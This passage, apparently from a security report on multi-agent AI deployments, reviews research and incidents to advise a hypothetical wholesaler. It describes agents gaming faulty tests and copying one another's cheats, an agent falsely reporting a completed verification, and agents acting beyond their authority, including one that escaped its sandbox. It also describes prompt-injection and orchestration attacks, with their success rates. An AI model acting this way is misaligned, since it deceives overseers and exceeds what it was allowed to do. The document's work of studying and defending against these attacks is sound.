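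Their experiments challenge current defences more directly. They wrote 8,400 business emails, half of which falsely claimed that the user had authorized a reply. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the halves apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The test was difficult because the filters received only the email and not the user's request, but the same is true when a company installs such a filter in front of its agents.

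The researchers also tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model with extra training to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, the ordinary model replied to 54% of the emails containing false claims, and SecAlign replied to 88%. On a separate set of more conventional attacks, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign reported only 55% of the attacks to the user, compared with 90% for the ordinary model. These results show that resistance to familiar attacks may not carry over to a plausible lie, though one trained model can't show that all such training fails.

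The prepared emails, sent without revision, worked less than 1% of the time. An automated attacker that knew the agent's standing instructions and could revise its messages after each failure succeeded in 96.7% of 150 cases. A low failure rate against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defense will stop a persistent attacker.

Clear instructions reduced unapproved actions in another test, where a colleague's email requested both a permitted internal task and an outside message that the user hadn't approved. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34% of cases, and in none after the user stated that outside messages needed sign-off. The same instruction reduced the older GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%. Adding it takes almost no effort, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for payments.

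Mellafe Zuvic reports tests in which 12 cheaper models attempted unauthorized actions 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 leading models. These were attempts in a sandbox, and one author wrote all the test cases. Still, a company that uses a cheap model for its ticket reader should expect more unauthorized requests to reach its checks.

Training and filters still reduce the number of bad requests that someone has to review, but they are unsuitable as the last check before a payment. OpenAI likewise writes that advisory checks should "never be the only protection" against effects that must not happen automatically.

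### Which actions need a person's approval

A fixed rule can't establish whether a customer has moved house, so some actions need a person's approval. Surapani and colleagues would allow low-risk reads with a narrow token and a log entry, and have the service check medium-risk operations automatically. They would require approval from a person only for outside messages, payments, deletions, permission changes and software releases. OpenAI's list of actions that need an independent check also includes changes to records.

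Approving only an agent's last step can be too late to protect sensitive data. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply controls what the agent sends in replies, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them another way. The company using the agent therefore also has to limit what the agent can read.

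AppOmni advises running privileged ServiceNow tools in supervised mode, but this works only if the approver can judge the request. Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare "Allow this action?" prompt makes the approver a confused deputy, because he can't see whose request he is authorizing. They recommend showing him the operation, the exact values, the kinds of data involved, the limits of the task and the sources that influenced the request. He should be able to approve the action once, edit it, narrow it or refuse it.

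At the wholesaler, an uninformative approval request would read "Records editor wants to update a customer record". A better one would show the old and new addresses side by side, give ticket 812 as the source of the new one, and include the fact that nobody has telephoned the customer yet. Ordinary code should fill in these details from the tool call, because if the records editor's model wrote the description, a hijacked model could describe a thief's address as a corrected spelling.

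### What approval costs

Suppose a large company's agents take 6,000 privileged actions a day, and a person needs 20 seconds to review each one. Reviewing every action would take about 33 hours a day, which is more than four people working full time could do. If automatic checks clear 95% of the actions, people review only the 300 that fall outside policy, which takes about 1.7 hours.

These figures are assumed, and the second is probably optimistic. The remaining 300 are the unusual cases, so they will take longer to judge. At two minutes each, judging them would take 10 hours.

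Published results also fall well short of a 95% reduction. Kolluri and colleagues measured how many approvals agents needed on tasks they completed successfully, assuming that a person reviews only actions that the system can't show to comply with policy. Basic data labels reduced the number by a factor of up to 1.5 on AgentDojo. Their own design, Prudentia, tells the agent about the rules so that it can take them into account when planning, and reduced the number by a factor of up to 1.9. That would still leave the company with more than 17 hours of reviews a day. Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a set of tasks that never required the agent to base its plan on untrusted text. Progent's 6% looks closer to the assumed 5%, but it counts changes to the rules, and one approved change can permit many actions.

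The savings therefore depend on what the agents do. A company whose agents mostly follow fixed procedures might get close to 1.7 hours, but one whose agents act on customers' messages probably won't.

Prudentia also lets the user approve data instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can read it once and mark it as trusted, which replaces ten separate approvals. The user has to read carefully, though, because any job an attacker planted in the email would become trusted too.

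Too many approval requests can make the process worthless, because, as Sharma and colleagues observe, people who can't keep up turn on automatic approval. SEAgent lets the user always allow a pattern, which creates a permanent exception. An exception for "ticket reader to records editor" would save the support manager many clicks but would also let through the next planted instruction that took the same path. If the wholesaler allows such exceptions at all, each should have an expiry date and cover only specific values.

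Asking the customer later can also reduce the work. If 60 customers change their address each day and the wholesaler telephones them all, at three minutes a call, the calls take three hours. Most of the harm from a false address comes when goods are shipped there, so the order system could instead hold the first shipment to any new address until somebody has called the customer. If only 20 of the 60 have an order waiting, the calls take one hour. Each call checks whether the new address is genuine, which neither the token nor the model could establish.

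## Testing before release and monitoring in use

One mislabelled tool or forgotten wildcard can make a carefully designed system insecure, so a company has to attack its own system before release and then monitor it for whatever the tests missed. Published experiments are a good source of attacks to try, but the success rates measured in them are harder to apply to a real business.

### The first attacks on orchestration

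*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tests attacks on the coordination between agents rather than on a single agent. The tests covered three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5. In each run, a user asked the system to open a web page or file that an attacker had prepared. The page or file contained text that imitated the status reports agents use to coordinate their work. If the attack succeeded, the orchestrator assigned further steps that ended with the attacker's program running.

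The researchers ran each variant 10 times. They report that a malicious web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, averaged across models. The true range is probably wider, because the paper seems to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files. In its model-by-model results, web page attacks on AutoGen succeeded in 67% to 77% of runs. Older forms of prompt injection almost never worked on the same systems.

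The choice of model greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. On MetaGPT, the web page attack succeeded 90% of the time with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Attacks sometimes succeeded even when an agent recognized them. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the program as malicious and wrote a warning next to it, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which had the program run.

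### Later tests and newer models

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks more like office software. An orchestrator directs one agent that queries a staff database and another that sends email. Only privileged users can see the database's confidential table, so the attacker plants text in the public table and waits for a privileged user to ask an innocent question.

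In tests of five models from 2025, with 3,000 trials each, GPT-4.1-mini leaked confidential data about once in every 4 to 9 queries, depending on the size of the database and how much the attacker knew about it. GPT-4.1 leaked once in every 17 to 56 queries. o4-mini leaked once in 3,000 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

In the next test, the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4, was the orchestrator and the weakest, GPT-4.1-mini, ran the sub-agents. The system leaked once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini had reworded the planted instruction, so the orchestrator received nothing that looked suspicious.

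*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found a similar effect in Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding products. The only change made to the products was to require the orchestrator to use a sub-agent. When the orchestrator read the stored material itself, Claude Opus 5 made one error in 180 runs under each of two attacks, and GPT-5.6-Sol made none in 180. When smaller models did the reading, the whole system's error rate depended on its weakest agent. The kitchen wholesaler would therefore learn little from testing its orchestrator with planted tickets if a cheaper model reads the tickets in daily use.

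In all these experiments, the attacker only supplies text. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) considers a sub-agent that is itself malicious, which could happen if the wholesaler's orchestrator dealt with a courier company's agent. The malicious agent tries to get the orchestrator to involve it in tasks outside its job, where it might obtain information it shouldn't have. The researchers simulated an orchestrator with nine sub-agents and tested six 2026 models, with three runs of 720 task executions for each model.

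In one set of tests, every agent used the same model, and the malicious agent had one opportunity and relied only on its own messages. It got involved in 28% of out-of-scope tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 85% with GPT-5.6-Sol. Most tasks still finished correctly, so users might not have noticed.

Telling the orchestrator not to accept claims of authority from other agents cut GPT-5.6-Sol's rate from 83% to 26% when the malicious agent offered no evidence for its claim, but had little effect when the agent invented an ongoing task to justify its involvement. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help.

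The influence could also outlast the attack. In one sequence of 100 tasks, the last attempt came at task 63, but unauthorized involvement peaked near task 80 because false claims had stayed in memory. A test that stops right after the last planted message could miss the later peak.

A company can't safely rely on security test results from another system. In *ACIArena*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 1,356 test cases on six open-source multi-agent systems that used older models. In a separate experiment, they changed the agents' roles but not the connections between agents, and one attack went from almost always succeeding to mostly failing. They also found that defences developed on simplified systems often failed on more realistic ones.

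### How closely the tests resemble commercial products

Most of these systems are simpler than commercial products, or at least different from them. Triedman and colleagues left out many business frameworks because those frameworks need more configuration. Naik and colleagues built their own system based on industry practice, and Zhang and colleagues used a simulation. Pan and colleagues found that many companies use fixed workflows, while the experiments mostly let an orchestrator choose the next agent.

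Some reports also emphasize the worst case. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes its six-agent system as representative of enterprise use, but it tested three 2024 models and gives only the highest success rate among them for each attack. Reporting the highest rate is useful for finding weaknesses, but it overstates the risk of that attack for a company that uses one of the other two models.

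Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. This may be the closest test to a working deployment. In one test group, a single message reached all six agents, and each disclosed private data and passed the message on. The message circulated for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. Such a firm limit is worth having in any multi-agent system. However, the platform had a public forum and a marketplace, which few support desks have, and the paper presents case studies without overall success rates.

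The experiments show that these attacks can work on systems with ordinary safeguards such as database access control, but not how often attackers succeed against businesses.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Agents can also lead one another to break rules even when nobody is attacking them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6-Luna. Vaid, who holds equity in a multi-agent start-up, registered the plans for all the experiments in advance.

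Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

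Rejecting cheats did not fully stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Suppose the wholesaler judges its support agents by how many tickets they close. One agent might close a difficult ticket without solving it, and others might copy it if they see the ticket listed as "resolved" in a shared log. Vaid's results make this plausible but don't demonstrate it, because every task was a programming problem and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results also don't show agents gaining permissions they lacked. Support agents are allowed to close tickets, so narrower tokens would not prevent this kind of cheating.

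The study suggests some precautions. The wholesaler should test its agents together, with access to each other's work, because testing each agent alone would have missed most of this behaviour. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. At the wholesaler, a person could check a sample of closed tickets before the log marks any as resolved.

Starting each job with a fresh agent may also help. When agents continued to a new problem, 70% cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

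Warnings work better before the system has accepted a cheat. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated if the record marked it as accepted. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied goals that spread between agents through ordinary messages, and also found that these goals failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

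### Four measures for a release test

The most common measure in this research is the attack success rate, but a system with a low rate can still be unsafe or useless. The wholesaler might use these four measures.

| Measure | How to test it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Plant instructions in tickets, attachments and agents' replies, then count the runs that end in a forbidden action | 0 in 300 runs |
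| Reach after a hijack | Use each agent's credentials without its model, and try every action in the inventory | 3 permissions for the ticket reader |
| Legitimate tasks blocked | Run the same ordinary jobs with the safeguards on and off | No more than 1 extra failure in 50 |
| Time to revoke access | Cancel an agent's authority during a job, then keep trying its old tokens at every service | 5 minutes, including at weekends |

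For the first measure, testers should count attempted and completed actions separately. If the ticket reader requests a payment and the payment service rejects it, the model failed but the safeguard worked. Many attempts are still a warning, because a later one might reach a service with a weaker check.

A test of reach measures how far an attack could spread after hijacking an agent. The result doesn't depend on whether an attack fools the model, so it stays the same when the model changes. The test can also show that two systems with the same attack success rate carry very different risks. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of six data-analysis systems, two of them commercial, therefore measured the spread of successful hijacks separately from their success rate.

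Security tests also need to count blocked legitimate tasks, because an agent can avoid every attack by refusing every task. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested two coding agents on 30 cases with planted instructions. The attack succeeded in seven cases against Codex (23.3%) and five against Claude Code (16.7%), a difference that could easily be chance. Codex completed 70.0% of its legitimate tasks, while Claude Code completed only 36.7%.

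Revocation needs its own test because, as OpenAI points out, terminating a task may leave a token valid at another service, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Suppose that at 10:00 the finance manager orders the invoice payer to stop. The agent stops at 10:02, but the payment service accepts its old token until 10:07. The time to revoke is seven minutes, so the wholesaler has missed its target.

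### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the wholesaler runs 300 attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%, or around 100 successful attacks in 10,000 comparable runs, though it could also be much lower. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives the approximate upper limit, so lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs.

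Comparable runs here are those in which someone has planted an instruction. If one ticket in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, 10,000 tickets include 10 attacks, and a 1% success rate gives an average of 0.1 successes. However, an attacker can file any number of tickets. A low success rate can also lead to a leak quickly in a large organisation. Naik and colleagues estimate that a rate of 1 in 500 could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people, which implies one exposed query per person per day.

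The runs also have to be independent. If the testers write 10 attacks and repeat each one 30 times, they have 300 runs but only 10 different attacks. In the extreme case where an attack either always works or never does, the repeats add nothing, and 10 clean results leave an upper limit of 26% on the success rate. The wholesaler should put writing different attacks ahead of repeating the same ones.

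Even a large and varied test can underestimate the risk, because attackers adapt. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked nothing in 3,000 runs of the *OMNI-LEAK* tests, which gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on its leak rate. But when Naik and colleagues removed the email agent and changed the attacker's goal to copying the data into a public table, the same model leaked about once in 78 queries on the smallest database, or about 13 times that limit.

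Repeating an attack can also be enough to make it succeed. When Zhang and colleagues gave the malicious agent up to 12 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once rose from below 20% to around 65% against two of the models. A release test should therefore include people or programs that change their approach after each failure, and should record how many attempts they needed. The fixed set of 300 attacks remains useful for checking whether an upgrade has made the system worse.

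### Logging the whole chain

Once the system is in use, the log should connect each action to the person who started the task. OpenAI recommends recording at least that person, the agent, the task, the tool and its destination, any approvals, and the result. For ticket 812, part of the wholesaler's log might look like this.

| Time | Agent | Acting for | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:05 | Ticket reader | Orchestrator, for the support manager | Read ticket 812 | Allowed |
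| 09:00:11 | Records editor | Orchestrator, for the support manager | Change customer 4172's delivery address | Support manager approved |
| 09:00:14 | Invoice payer | Orchestrator, for the support manager | Release a payment | Refused; no token |

The third entry deserves an immediate alert even though the payment failed, because nothing in an address change involves payments.

Every entry for a task also needs the same task number, and ordinary code has to attach it because a model might leave it out. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that orchestration software often fails to track where an instruction came from. In one of Microsoft Research's tests, an attacker got one agent to collect private information from another. The first agent rephrased the request as friendly questions of its own, and after that nothing in the conversation pointed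 to the attacker. Only a record of messages across all the agents could have revealed the source.

The services and the software around the model should write the log, since an agent's own account may be false. In another of those tests, an agent reported completing a verification, but the system logs contained no evidence of it. The log can usually hold a reference to each ticket instead of the full text, which would create a second store of customer data to protect.

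The wholesaler can then compare the tools used with the task. An address change should involve only the ticket reader, records editor and mail sender, so a call to any other agent should raise an alert. An unusual number of calls may also indicate an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, successful attacks added an average of 4.43 tool calls per task, compared with 0.58 for unsuccessful ones. They haven't tested how reliable an alarm based on the number of calls would be, and it would miss an attack that only swaps one address for another.

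### Detecting stolen credentials

When a thief uses an agent's stolen cloud credentials, AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records the actions under the agent's own role, so the role name alone does not reveal the theft. AgentCore agents normally use only a few AWS services, such as those for running models and writing logs. Elastic, which sells log analysis software, publishes a detection rule called *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime*. The rule raises an alert when an agent's role successfully uses a service outside that group for the first time.

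The rule runs every five minutes and rates each alert as high severity. The investigator first identifies which agent the role belongs to, then checks what the role did and whether the requests came from an outside network. If the use was unauthorized, Elastic advises revoking the role's active sessions, replacing any related secrets and reviewing everything the role has done since the first unusual call. Developers should tell the security team before they add a new integration, because it can cause a false alarm.

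The rule needs adjusting before a company relies on it, because it covers only roles whose names begin with "AgentCore-" or contain "BedrockAgentCore". A customer that followed AWS's advice and wrote its own roles may have named them differently, and the rule will miss those roles until someone edits the filter.

Despite its title, the rule also doesn't check where a request came from. It excludes calls to AgentCore and to the service that stores container images, because agents use both legitimately, so it would probably miss much of what Zenity Labs did with the old default role, such as starting other agents and downloading their images. The wholesaler could add a second alert for requests from unfamiliar networks, and a third for when any agent other than the orchestrator starts another agent.

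### Agents inside a vendor's platform

These methods work best when the company runs the agents itself. Many companies send their agents' traffic through a gateway, which can inspect and log each request. But The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026), an article apparently written by a security vendor, points out that agents running inside Salesforce, Slack or Microsoft 365 may never send anything through the customer's gateway. For example, an agent can read a customer record and comment on it entirely within Salesforce.

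The customer then has only the logs that the vendor provides, and these may leave out part of the chain. In Zenity's Copilot Studio demonstration, the activity page of the agent that sent the emails didn't show that another agent had called it. A log that contains only the last step can make a confused deputy attack look like ordinary work. OpenAI accepts that customers may be unable to see some of a provider's infrastructure, and advises them to find out what evidence the provider can supply.

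Gateways are still worth using for the agents a company hosts itself, but they need protection too. The Hacker News reports that attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway for AI traffic, in March 2026. The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and the security company CloudSEK estimated that more than 2,500 organisations were exposed.

Before buying a platform, the wholesaler should ask the vendor to run one delegated task and export the log. The log should show who started the task, every agent involved, and each record they read or changed. If the vendor can't provide this, the wholesaler should not let agents on that platform make payments or take other actions that are hard to reverse, because the wholesaler would struggle to find out afterwards who had caused them.

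## Whether safeguards have kept pace with deployment

The wholesaler can test its own system, but it takes evidence from many companies to judge whether companies in general have deployed agents faster than they can secure them. Most of that evidence comes from surveys that security vendors paid for. The surveys are fairly good evidence that controls are missing, but much weaker evidence of how often the missing controls have caused harm.

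### What companies say about their controls

Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

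The 70% figure covers companies that have dropped approval for some decisions, which could include harmless ones such as sorting tickets. It is more worrying that roughly three in ten would let an agent change a production environment or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work.

*82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), a survey of 418 IT and security professionals, suggests more caution. Of those surveyed, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but have people review riskier ones, and another 24% keep a person involved in most tasks. Only 13% reported fully autonomous agents.

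The evidence on tracing agents' actions is more consistent. In a Palo Alto Networks report, 40% of organizations had trouble retracing AI agents' actions (cited in Pogorelec, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 68% of organizations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that many companies would struggle to investigate an incident.

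Comparing two answers from the same respondents avoids differences in who took part. In Illumio's survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% could audit every action. Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents, reports that 94% of respondents to a survey it sponsored were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. At least 61% were therefore confident even though they did not give agents least-privilege access.

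In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 418 people, 68% had high confidence in their visibility into agents, and 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year, so at least half gave both answers. The two answers can be consistent, since a company that looks for unknown agents will find more of them and may have good reason to feel confident afterwards.

In Illumio's survey, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, which is the most direct evidence that deployment came first. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and "AI tools" covers more than agents, so the true figure for agents could be quite different. But few companies seem to be slowing deployment to let safeguards catch up. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that only 2.5% of respondents to the Cequence-sponsored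 survey had paused deployment over risk or governance concerns.

### Why incident rates range from 47% to 95%

Surveys of incidents disagree much more. The Cloud Security Alliance alone published two incident rates within a week in April 2026. The survey of 418 people, which Token Security paid for, found 65%, while *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which Zenity paid for, found 47%. Both sponsors sell agent security products and helped write the questions.

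The highest rates come from ServiceNow and the security company Trellix. *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* (Kelly, 2026) reports ServiceNow's figure, and *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Trellix's. TechInformed describes the Cequence-sponsored survey by the research firm EMA.

| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | What it counted | Share |
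|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, September and November 2025 | Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| EMA | Cequence Security | 202 decision-makers at large firms using or evaluating agents | An agent acting outside its intended scope or access | 65% |
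| Illumio | Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% |
| ServiceNow | ServiceNow | Cybersecurity leaders; the figure is for UK firms | An agent-related security incident in the past year | 88% |
| Trellix | Trellix | 600 chief information security officers | "Insider risk" from agents | 95% |

The two 65% figures depend heavily on what counts as an incident. In EMA's survey, 29% of respondents reported measurable harm to the organisation, and another 36% reported a near miss. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, everyone who reported an incident also reported material business impact. The share of respondents reporting harm was therefore more than twice as high in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey as in EMA's.

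Illumio's 76% is broader still, because it includes warning signs. About a quarter of respondents reported that AI had connected to a system without security approval, which could happen without data loss. Trellix's "insider risk" may not require an incident. Before using the 88%, a buyer should ask ServiceNow how many people it polled and what it counted.

Differences in the surveys' wording or in who answered them probably account for most of the 18-percentage-point gap between the Cloud Security Alliance's two rates. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since random samples of this size would each have a margin of error of about 5 points. A sudden rise in incidents is also an unlikely explanation, because the surveys were only a few months apart and each asked about the previous year.

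The Zenity-sponsored survey found that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53% of organisations, while 8% of respondents said this never happened, leaving 39% in neither group. But Zenity's chief executive describes such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which seems to count everyone who did not answer "never".

None of these rates describes businesses as a whole. Only 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in a business function, so the share of all firms that have had an incident with an agent is almost certainly below 65%. The rates could also be too low for companies that use agents, because some incidents go unnoticed. In the Zenity-sponsored survey, 44% of respondents had little or no confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents.

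### Confirmed harm

The surveys don't separate out incidents in which one agent passed work to another, so evidence on delegation has to come from individual cases. Several real incidents in 2026 involved agents, but in most of them attackers had not hijacked a company's own agents.

In some attacks, the agents belonged to the attacker. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a criminal who used a multi-agent system to steal other organisations' credentials. Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach in which an agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and accessed personal data, according to *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026). A company can't prevent such attacks by narrowing the authority that its own agents pass to one another, although narrower credentials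 might limit the damage.

Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) covers a confirmed data loss at WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers. On 30 October, an agent retrieved customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool. A researcher later came forward and said that his security-testing agent had left its isolated environment. WorkOS found four gaps in its own security that had let the agent in. Kelly notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have also reported agents getting out of control this year.

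Companies' own agents have also caused harm without an attacker. The security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public code repositories, where coding agents had put them during code reviews (The Hacker News, *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub*, 2026). On a smaller scale, an assistant booking gym classes in Australia removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and couldn't undo the change (GovTech Review, *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, 2026).

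The attack that most resembles misuse of delegation may not have involved an agent. In June 2026, an attacker broke into the systems that connect Klue, a market intelligence service, to its customers' software, and used the access those customers had delegated to Klue. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the attacker reached customers' sales data in Salesforce, including data belonging to security companies.

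There seems to be no public case in which an outsider hijacked one of a company's agents, used it to make another agent act, and caused a customer a confirmed loss. This is somewhat reassuring, since AppOmni published a working demonstration more than a year ago. But a company that can't trace its agents' actions might record such an attack as an ordinary data leak, and it may have no duty to publish the details. Another possible explanation, suggested by the Klue attack, is that stealing access directly is still easier than manipulating a chain of models into misusing it.

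### SalesBleed and the fixes vendors made

Researchers keep finding ways such an attack could start. On 24 September 2026, Zenity published details of SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses in Salesforce's Agentforce. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how an outsider could plant instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. Salesforce saved the enquiry as a customer record, and an agent that later processed the record could follow the instructions and send out company names and deal sizes. The outsider needed no account, and no employee had to click on anything.

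This is second-order prompt injection with an additional flaw. Salesforce's Trusted URLs control was supposed to stop agents from leaking data through web links, but the researchers found a way around it. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce closed the bypass on 18 August.

The damage SalesBleed could do depended on the access delegated to the sub-agent. Zenity says the planted text could have requested anything the sub-agent's record-search tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts. Poireault describes a demonstration by researchers, so SalesBleed counts as a demonstrated weakness rather than a confirmed attack.

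Salesforce had dealt with a similar problem a year earlier in the ForcedLeak case, where researchers also used the public enquiry form. According to Nudge Security, Noma Labs reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs for Agentforce on 8 September. That fix blocked one way for data to leave, but an agent could still follow instructions in a stranger's text. Another research team, Aim Labs, had found a related weakness in a Microsoft product and warned that the problem was not confined to Microsoft (The Hacker News, 2025).

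Zenity says the same danger exists wherever an agent reads outsiders' records, can display links or images, and has access to sensitive data. A customer can reduce the risk without waiting for the next patch by removing one of these conditions. For example, it could stop the agent that reads new enquiries from accessing existing accounts.

An agent that researchers built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio leaked customer data. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months, according to a post published by the Cloud Security Alliance. The researchers' tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter for planted instructions, so a differently worded attack might still work.

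The table compares these responses with those to the disclosures in ServiceNow, AgentCore and Copilot Studio described earlier.

| Disclosure | What the vendor did | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak in Agentforce | Enforced Trusted URLs after 42 days | Fixed a defect |
| SalesBleed in Agentforce | Closed the bypass after 49 to 78 days | Fixed a defect |
| Impersonation in ServiceNow | Released a patch after 7 days | Fixed a defect |
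| Data leak from a Copilot Studio agent | Released a fix within two months | Fixed a defect |
| Package names in AgentCore's software kit | Released a second fix after researchers got around the first | Fixed a defect |
| AgentCore's default role | Added a warning, then narrowed the role months later | Changed a default |
| Access to AgentCore agents' credentials | Made them harder to obtain on new agents | Changed a default |
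| Agent discovery in Now Assist | Clarified the documentation; announced no change to the three defaults | Changed documentation only |
| Connected agents in Copilot Studio | Published advice on a related setting; no direct public reply | Changed documentation only |

Vendors fixed problems fairly quickly when someone could bypass a security control, but they acted more slowly, or left the setting unchanged, when the product was working as designed. The two disclosures that led only to documentation are the two most directly about agents calling one another. Nine well-publicized cases are too few to establish a pattern, and ServiceNow has since added related controls such as role masking. Still, buyers shouldn't assume that a vendor will treat an unsafe connection between agents as something to fix.

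### What government agencies advise

Government cyber security agencies recommend much more caution than most companies report exercising. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the Australian Signals Directorate and other partners. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether a simpler tool would do the job, or whether the organisation could drop the task.

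Several of their recommendations apply directly to delegation:

- Each delegation should expire and leave a record of who granted the authority.
- Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.
- Separate agents should coordinate work, read information and take actions, with strict limits on what passes between them.
- An agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain.
- The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, and agents should never make that decision.

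The agencies also want companies to expand an agent's access gradually, be able to return to an earlier version, and rehearse their response to a hijacked agent. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to monitor agents and be able to stop them.

The agencies' suggestion that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes looks weak in light of the tests. If the agents read the same planted text, they may make the same mistake, and adding more votes won't help much. A fixed rule outside the models would be more dependable.

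The guidance restricts agents to low-risk tasks but also describes how to approve high-stakes actions, so it is unclear which tasks a company may give them. A strict reading would keep the wholesaler's agents away from payments and probably from customer records, which contain personal data, while a looser one would allow both with a person's approval. The document contains dozens of recommendations but no minimum set that a company must meet before deploying agents.

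Even so, the agencies also consider the safeguards immature, and they have no security product to sell. They describe gaps in security tools and standards, and say current tests are so limited that reliably validating an agent system is "nearly impossible". They advise companies to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency until the tools, standards and tests improve. By that standard, a company that lets agents change production systems unchecked has moved too fast, even if it has had no incidents.

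### Who should make the settings safe

The agencies address both vendors and customers, who often disagree about which of them should act. Researchers at AppOmni, Zenity and Unit 42 object to defaults that connect agents or give them wide access before the customer has made a choice. Their employers sell products that find such settings, but AWS and ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour the researchers described.

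The vendors reply that the products work as documented and that customers must configure them for production. This position protects vendors from blame and keeps their products easy to try. It is also partly right, since only the customer knows what its agents need. ServiceNow has interests on both sides because it sells both agents and software for managing them. Its head of security, Ben de Bont, told Kelly that this year's incidents are a warning about AI "deployed without the right controls".

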